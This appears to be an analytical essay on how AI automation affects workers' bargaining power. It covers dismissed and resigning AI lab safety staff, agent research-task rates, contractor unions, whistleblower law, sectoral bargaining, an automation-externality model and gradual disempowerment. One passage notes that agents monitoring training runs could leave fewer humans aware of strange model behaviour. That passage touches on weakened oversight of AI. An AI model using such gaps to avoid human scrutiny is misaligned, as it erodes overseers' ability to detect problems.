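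OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff. Employees who don't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong may avoid outside evaluators altogether. The three wrote that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Safety researchers can probably find another well-paid job more easily than a factory worker can, but they would lose their access to OpenAI's unreleased models, so changing jobs would protect their income better than their influence.

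Other employees have left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, left after months of urging stronger limits in the Pentagon deal, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

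In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told safety-minded staff to resign. Hirschman's theory of exit and voice suggests a risk in this advice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its strongest critics. If 20 of a laboratory's 100 safety researchers resign and it replaces them with people less worried about safety, the next objection will have less support. Resignations would put more pressure on the company if it couldn't replace the people who left, or if the resignations persuaded voters and lawmakers to act.

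Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees still at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. If they do, it will be hard to know how much the staff influenced the decision, because both companies also face pressure from governments and from their own recent incidents. Some employees are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. That could protect the public from some risks, but the companies could still use those models to do their researchers' work.

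### Can AI replace the people who build it?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so agents can't necessarily do 46% of all such work. Still, an employer that sees the success rate double in seven months has reason to expect to need fewer people. That expectation could weaken employees' position before anyone loses a job, as Estlund argues about automation in general.

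Agents are still poor substitutes for a whole researcher, because research tasks depend on one another. Suppose a project consists of four such tasks and fails if any one of them fails. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each task, regardless of how it did on the others, would finish the project without help about 4% of the time. At the March rate of 23%, that figure would be 0.3%, and at 90% it would be 66%. Researchers might therefore keep most of their leverage while agents improve from 23% to 46%, then lose much of it in the next doubling.

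For now, agents seem to make researchers more productive rather than unnecessary. More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, according to Fortune (2026). People still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. As long as that lasts, researchers' higher productivity can offset the bargaining power the company gains from having agents as an alternative to them.

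AI researchers also have leverage because they are scarce. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years, and the technology changes so fast that newcomers are hard to train. Rival companies would hire many of these researchers immediately, while garment workers whose factories moved abroad often found that nearby factories were closing too. The researchers also build the systems that might replace them, so they could refuse to do that work.

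But the agents are best at checking training runs, which is work that matters in a strike. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they succeeded at 79% of these tasks but failed at 75% of the complex coding needed to run finished models. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies can't withstand strikes because their systems need constant maintenance. This is probably true of keeping a product like ChatGPT working, but less true of supervising a training run already under way.

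Automating those checks could also reduce what staff know. An employee who monitors a training run may notice a model behaving strangely and report it. If an agent monitors the run instead, the company may still detect the problem, but fewer people will learn about it, and they will be easier to silence. Offshoring didn't have a similar effect, because the American workers it displaced weren't usually the ones who could have spotted dangers in the new factory.

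If a laboratory eventually needs 50 researchers instead of 1,000, those 50 may be extremely hard to replace. The company could pay them more and choose people who agree with its plans. Their scarcity would then protect their pay without giving more influence to anyone worried about safety. The OpenAI letter worked in 2023 because nearly everyone signed it. A smaller staff might be just as united, but the company could win over 50 people more easily than 1,000.

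### Contractors and whistleblowers

Many people who see AI fail don't work for the company that builds it. In 2021 and 2022, the outsourcing firm Sama employed 51 workers in Nairobi to review graphic text and images for ChatGPT, for less than $2 an hour. They say that the work caused lasting psychological harm and that they weren't properly told what it involved. In May 2023, 150 people who did such work for ChatGPT, TikTok and Meta formed a union. But a union at a contractor has little leverage over a developer that can send the work to another contractor or country.

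AI can make these workers even easier to replace. In 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions, the contractor GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who rated the answers of Google's AI. Wired's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025) cites documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system that could do their job. Google said the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. So a rater who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may have no manager at the company that could fix it.

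Whistleblower laws protect some people who report dangers from AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously inside the company.

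SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an ordinary product team or a rater at GlobalLogic would have to rely on other laws. SB 53 might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers either, even if the company did dismiss them for talking to METR, because the law doesn't list private evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

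The threshold also excludes most of the errors that frontline workers see. A triage system that harms one patient at a time would probably not meet it, although a separate California law protects hospital staff who complain about the quality of care. European Union law protects a wider group, including people who work for contractors and subcontractors, but generally only if they report a breach of EU law. An annotator in Nairobi who thinks a chatbot is unsafe would struggle to get protection under either California or EU law.

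## Which forms of voice would survive if labour were needed less

A strike works only while the employer needs people to do the work, but people can still vote when they are retired or unemployed. Most other forms of worker voice depend on employers needing labour to varying degrees, so AI would weaken some of them much sooner than others.

At the American insurer with 200 claims handlers, AI could do a third of their tasks, or it could do nearly all of them, leaving the insurer needing only ten people for unusual claims. Some employers already report large cuts. According to *The AI Layoff Trap*, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. But no economy has yet automated nearly all its work, so the last column of this table is a judgement rather than a finding.

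| Form of voice | What gives it force | AI does a third of the tasks | AI does nearly all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | The employer loses output | Strong if every claim still needs a person | Very weak, except for a few specialists |
| Fixed-term contract clause | Arbitrators and courts enforce it | Strong | Strong until it expires, then hard to renew |
| Works council consent | A statute and a binding conciliation board | Strong over monitoring, weak over job cuts | Few decisions left that need consent |
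| Sector-wide bargaining | Strikes, or a law that binds every employer | Strong where the law supports it | Weak, because some employers have no staff to cover |
| Standards board | A law that gives workers seats | Moderate | Could last if the law lets it regulate AI itself |
| Licensed human | Working without one is illegal | Strong | Strong, but only for a few people |
| Rights over data and likeness | Developers need permission | Strong for famous people and new information | Uncertain |
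| Pension-fund and employee ownership | Shareholders elect the board | Weak while stakes are small | No weaker, unless workers lose their shares with their jobs |
| Votes | The number of voters | Strong but slow | Strong only if governments still respond to voters |

### What depends on having a workforce

A strike's force depends on how the insurer divides work between AI and its staff. A strike still stops all claims if AI does a third of the work on each one, but if AI settles the simplest third of claims without a person, the insurer can keep paying those customers during the strike. The union therefore has a reason to bargain over the division of work even when nobody's job is at risk.

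A contract clause can outlast the leverage that won it, as the Hollywood writers found. But if AI goes from doing a third of the tasks to nearly all of them before the clause expires, the staff will have to ask to renew it when a strike would cost the insurer almost nothing. Pennsylvania's agreement with its state employees avoids this problem by having no end date, but a private employer would probably be harder to persuade to accept such a term.

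Works councils get their powers from a statute, so a loss of leverage by workers doesn't weaken them directly. But German law ties many workers' rights to the number of employees. For example, workers fill half the seats on the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, and a third in companies with 501 to 2,000. This board appoints and oversees management. A company that shrank from 2,400 employees to 400 could lose all its worker directors without any change in the law. The German parliament could prevent this by basing the thresholds on revenue instead.

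The council's right of consent has a similar gap. It applies to software that can monitor employees, and when an AI agent settles claims by itself, there are no employees to monitor.

### When the law requires a person

Some laws reserve work for licensed people. An airliner, for example, must have two pilots however good its autopilot is. Suppose a state required a licensed adjuster to approve every rejection of an insurance claim, and ten adjusters could do this for an entire insurer. Even with better AI, the insurer couldn't legally reject a claim without them, so they could win high pay and refuse to sign rejections they thought were wrong. Of the forms of voice that workers exercise on the job, this one is probably the most likely to survive if AI does nearly everything.

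The rule would give ten people a say and leave the other 190 with none. The insurer could also lobby to loosen it, until one adjuster was approving thousands of rejections a day with no time to read them. As AI improved, the adjusters would be among the few remaining costs of handling a claim, and the insurer might have a good case for repeal. If AI made fewer mistakes than people, the rule could harm customers, just as a rule that kept safer driverless cars off the road would harm passengers.

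### Shares and information

Shareholders keep their votes even if the company employs nobody, and their income may rise as wages fall. Pension funds hold shares on behalf of millions of workers, and they may soon be able to buy shares in Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) notes that the company is expected to go public.

But pension funds usually own a small part of each company, and their trustees generally have to put members' financial interests first. A nurse's pension fund gains if an insurer it has shares in replaces its claims handlers cheaply. Founders can also keep control through shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Employees who own their own company have more reason to protect its jobs. In many American schemes, however, the company buys back people's shares after they leave, so a company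 that automates gradually also buys out the owners who might have objected. Letting former employees keep their voting shares would solve this.

People who supply AI developers with information have another possible source of leverage. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others bargain as groups over how developers use their work. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero unless its producers can control who gets it. One reporter's articles also make little difference to an AI model, so a developer can ignore one reporter who withholds them but would find it harder to ignore a whole industry that did the same.

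Under this proposal, organisations that people trust would represent large groups of producers in negotiations over payment, what developers must report, and limits on what an AI system may be used for. Those limits would give people a say over deployment even if they had never worked for the developer. Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify or expand exemptions from competition law, which can otherwise treat such a group as a cartel. They also urge producers to stop developers from taking the same material without permission, which would undermine a refusal to supply it much as replacement workers undermine a strike.

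They consider two alternatives to collective bargaining and find both insufficient. Governments could regulate AI directly, but AI companies have political influence and rules are hard to coordinate across borders. Developers could release their models openly, but the best models may stay closed, and people may need a lot of capital to profit from the open ones.

The proposal suits freelancers and publishers better than employees, because an employer usually owns what its staff produce at work. The insurer could train an AI system on 20 years of its handlers' decisions without asking them. Developers also have alternatives, including material they have already collected and data that AI generates. They will still need information about new events, such as a council meeting held yesterday, but if AI can do nearly all the work, it may be able to report on those events too.

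### Stronger unions and a duty to consult

The best-known proposal for strengthening American unions is the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which the House passed in 2020 and 2021 but the Senate did not. It would fine employers who retaliate against union supporters, ban the permanent replacement of strikers and provide arbitration when a new union can't get a first contract. Poydock and Sanders recommend such bills as AI policy in the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026). They argue that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them act on that knowledge.

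The Act would address a real weakness, since about 130 million American workers have no union to negotiate over AI for them, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Its fines would also reduce the fear of dismissal that seems to have discouraged union campaigns in places exposed to Chinese imports. But the Act would strengthen workers' right to bargain more than their bargaining power. An employer that couldn't permanently replace strikers could still run its AI systems during a strike. The Act could help many people win limits on AI if AI did a third of the work, but if AI did nearly all of it, the Act would mostly protect the right of a few people to strike without much effect.

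Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry group, objects to all union limits on AI. In a statement published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he argued that they would slow wage and economic growth, and that unions should press for better programmes for displaced workers. Machines have replaced lift operators and many other workers, and most people are richer as a result. His argument is stronger against limits that only preserve jobs than against limits on surveillance or unsafe systems, and help for displaced workers gives them no say over how employers use AI. In the same article, Seth Harris, a former acting labour secretary, says that trying to reduce the risks to workers is reasonable even though nobody knows how AI will affect jobs.

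*Strike while AI is hot*, by the think tank IPPR, proposes that British employers be legally required to disclose their use of AI to staff and to consult or even negotiate with them before introducing it. It also proposes putting workers on company boards. A duty to consult doesn't depend on workers' leverage, so it could survive even if employers no longer needed most workers. But as the European rules show, an employer that only has to consult its staff can listen to them and then go ahead anyway.

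Consultation also covers only some of the decisions that matter. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, build on projects from the 1970s in which Scandinavian unions and researchers designed workplace technology together. They think people can influence how an organisation adapts an AI model to its own work, but see no realistic way for community groups to take part in training the largest models, because of the money and scale involved. The insurer's handlers could help decide which claims an AI agent may reject, but not how its developer trained the underlying model.

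IPPR also proposes a levy to create a shared fund for people who move between jobs. Each worker could spend part of it on union membership, training or legal help. This would let people support a union without having a long-term employer. But if the levy were on payrolls, the fund would shrink as companies needed fewer people. A levy on profits or on the use of AI would avoid that.

### Bargaining across an industry

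An insurer that agrees with its union to limit AI may lose customers to a rival that hasn't. Under sector-wide bargaining, unions and employers set standards for a whole industry, so companies can't gain by undercutting them. The Danish evidence on offshoring is consistent with this, since the threat of moving work abroad did more damage where a union bargained with a single firm. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (2026) argues that high union density alone has sometimes failed to protect workers from technological change. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* points out that the PRO Act doesn't include sector-wide bargaining.

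American employers don't have to bargain as a group, although some in construction and entertainment choose to. Most states can't require it, because federal labour law overrides, or "preempts", state rules on private-sector bargaining. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026), Patrick Oakford proposes that Congress lift this preemption for bargaining between unions and groups of employers over AI and related technologies, which would let states set up their own systems.

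Oakford's brief also covers industry standard boards, in which workers and employers help write rules for their industry. A possible model is California's Fast Food Council, which has representatives of both and can set binding wage standards. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti cites it as a precedent for AI standards.

States already have some freedom where federal labour law doesn't apply. *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* (Block and Sachs, 2026) reports that 70,000 ride-hailing drivers in Massachusetts won a union in the spring of 2026. The state could create a bargaining system for them because federal labour law doesn't currently treat them as employees. The drivers will also test whether sector-wide bargaining discourages people from joining a union, since they can get the same terms without joining.

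Lynn Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the union federation AFL-CIO, is one of the strongest critics of lifting preemption. She warns on the blog OnLabor that preemption has also stopped states from weakening unions. Republicans control the governorship and both legislative chambers in more states than Democrats do. Even in states that lean Democratic, employers can spend heavily to defeat reforms, and the governors of Virginia, Colorado and California have recently vetoed pro-union bills. Rhinehart suggests changing federal law instead, so that the National Labor Relations Board would have to grant workers' requests for multi-employer bargaining unless an employer showed that such bargaining was impossible.

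Oakford's proposal is narrower than a general repeal of preemption, so a state hostile to unions would have less room to attack them. But the dockworkers' contract is itself an agreement with many employers about automation, and it covers ports in Texas. Texas might try to restrict that agreement unless Congress set minimum rights that states could add to but not reduce. Setting those minimums would answer much of Rhinehart's objection, though it would probably make the bill harder to pass.

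*Politics, Preemption, and Minimum Labor Standards*, a law review article, argues that courts should strike down more of the labour standards that unions have won from states, especially those that bypass the federal bargaining process. Courts could therefore strike down a standards board set up without new federal legislation. Separately, the Roosevelt Institute reports that a presidential order directs the attorney general to challenge state AI rules that conflict with federal policy.

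If AI did nearly all the work, a sector-wide agreement might no longer cover the most automated companies, since an insurer with no claims handlers would have no one for the terms to apply to. A standards board could still make rules for that insurer if the law let the board regulate AI as well as working conditions. Rhinehart argues that such boards are no substitute for unions. Workers' representatives on a board would be weaker without an organisation to do research and put pressure on politicians, but the board might still exist after the union had lost most of its members.

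### The sales that other firms lose

*The AI Layoff Trap* identifies a problem that a union at one company can't be expected to solve. Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI can do the same job for 30, so automation saves 70. The worker replaces 30 of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and so loses 70. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses 35 in sales. With seven equal firms, the firm that automated loses only 5 of that, and its six rivals lose the other 30.

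Suppose the cost of fitting AI into a firm's operations rises steadily, from nothing for the first job to 100 for the last. Each firm keeps automating as long as the 70 it saves on a job exceeds that cost plus the 5 it loses in its own sales, so it stops at 65% of jobs. The firms' combined profits would be highest if each stopped at 35%, because each automated job loses them 35 in sales between them. Even if every firm knows this, each will still automate 65%, because it gains by doing so whatever the others do.

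A union can win severance pay, which makes each layoff more expensive and gives laid-off workers something to spend. In this example, severance of 20 per job at every firm would reduce automation to about 46%. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that such bargaining can't correct the problem, because most of the lost sales hurt the owners of rival firms, who have no part in the negotiation and whose remaining workers have lost nothing. By the model's formulas, severance of about 32 at every firm would reduce automation to 35%. But unions would reach that figure only by accident, because they would bargain over their members' losses, not other firms' sales.

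Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation even less. If all profits went to workers, automation would fall only from 65% to about 61%. Firms wouldn't share profits voluntarily, because each would bear the full cost and get back only part of workers' extra spending.

An agreement between firms could limit automation in theory. If four of the seven firms cooperated, they would automate 50% of jobs, and if all seven did, they would automate 35%. But each firm would gain by breaking the agreement, and its rivals couldn't easily see how much it had automated. Sector-wide bargaining could help with both problems, because the law can bind every employer and a union has members inside each one. Bargaining within a single industry would still not account for most of the lost sales. Claims handlers spend far more on food and rent than on insurance, so their layoffs would mainly hurt grocers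 and landlords.

*The AI Layoff Trap* therefore recommends a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it imposes on other firms, which is 30 in this example. The recommendation depends on displaced workers losing income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, their extra spending would help other firms, and companies would automate too little. American employment data don't yet show widespread job losses, so the model is a warning about what could happen. The tax would move part of the decision to automate from the workplace to the legislature.

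### Would legal rights outlast the need for workers?

Licences, works councils, standards boards and taxes all depend on governments continuing to care what ordinary people want. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that got most of its revenue from AI companies' profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or represent them. It could keep holding elections but give more weight to the companies that funded it, and those companies could use that influence to win laws that favoured further automation.

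Members of Congress became slightly less likely to vote with unions as robots spread, which is a small hint of this. Countries that depend on oil offer a larger comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments with oil money have little incentive to look after their citizens, and proposes taxing AI before dependence on AI revenue puts other governments in the same position. The paper is wrong that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and both governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services. But Saudi citizens can't elect their national government or form independent unions, so the comparison is better evidence that people could lose their say than that they would lose their income.

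When a country became a democracy may matter more than where its revenue comes from. Norway was a democracy with strong unions before it found oil, and it still is. Kenworthy notes in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* that established democracies have hardly ever fallen in countries with a GDP per head above $10,000. This is good evidence that political rights can survive large economic changes. But all those countries, including Norway, still needed most of their adults to work, so their history can't show what would happen in a country that didn't.

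Pensioners are a closer precedent. They can't strike, and few employers need them, but politicians in most rich countries are afraid to cut their pensions. Since 2010 British policy has been to raise the state pension each year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Pensioners have kept this protection because they vote in large numbers and because younger people expect to retire too. If AI did nearly all the work, most adults, and so most voters, would be in a similar position.

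Pensioners keep their incomes without working, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that this is because their societies still run on other people's work. The government needs pensioners' children to pay taxes and staff hospitals, and those children would object if it stopped paying pensions. Even so, pensioners have no say over how their former employers use technology, which shows how limited such protection can be.

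*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states might neglect citizens whose labour had no value, and that power could pass to a few owners, executives and officials. It doubts that this group would lose power too, as long as AI systems did what the group wanted. Workers would have lost their say whether or not the group kept its power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. Voters may interrupt that advance. Brookings (2026) reports that public anxiety and competition for votes in an election year have produced many proposals on AI and work, which it calls "a soup, not a plan". The Williams for KY campaign's *Worker's Rights in the AI Economy Plan* would guarantee collective bargaining over the deployment of AI at work. Such promises may come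 to nothing, but politicians make them because they still need workers' votes. While AI does only a third of the work, governments also need workers' taxes and employers need their labour, so people who want a permanent legal say over AI have more ways to get it than they would have later.
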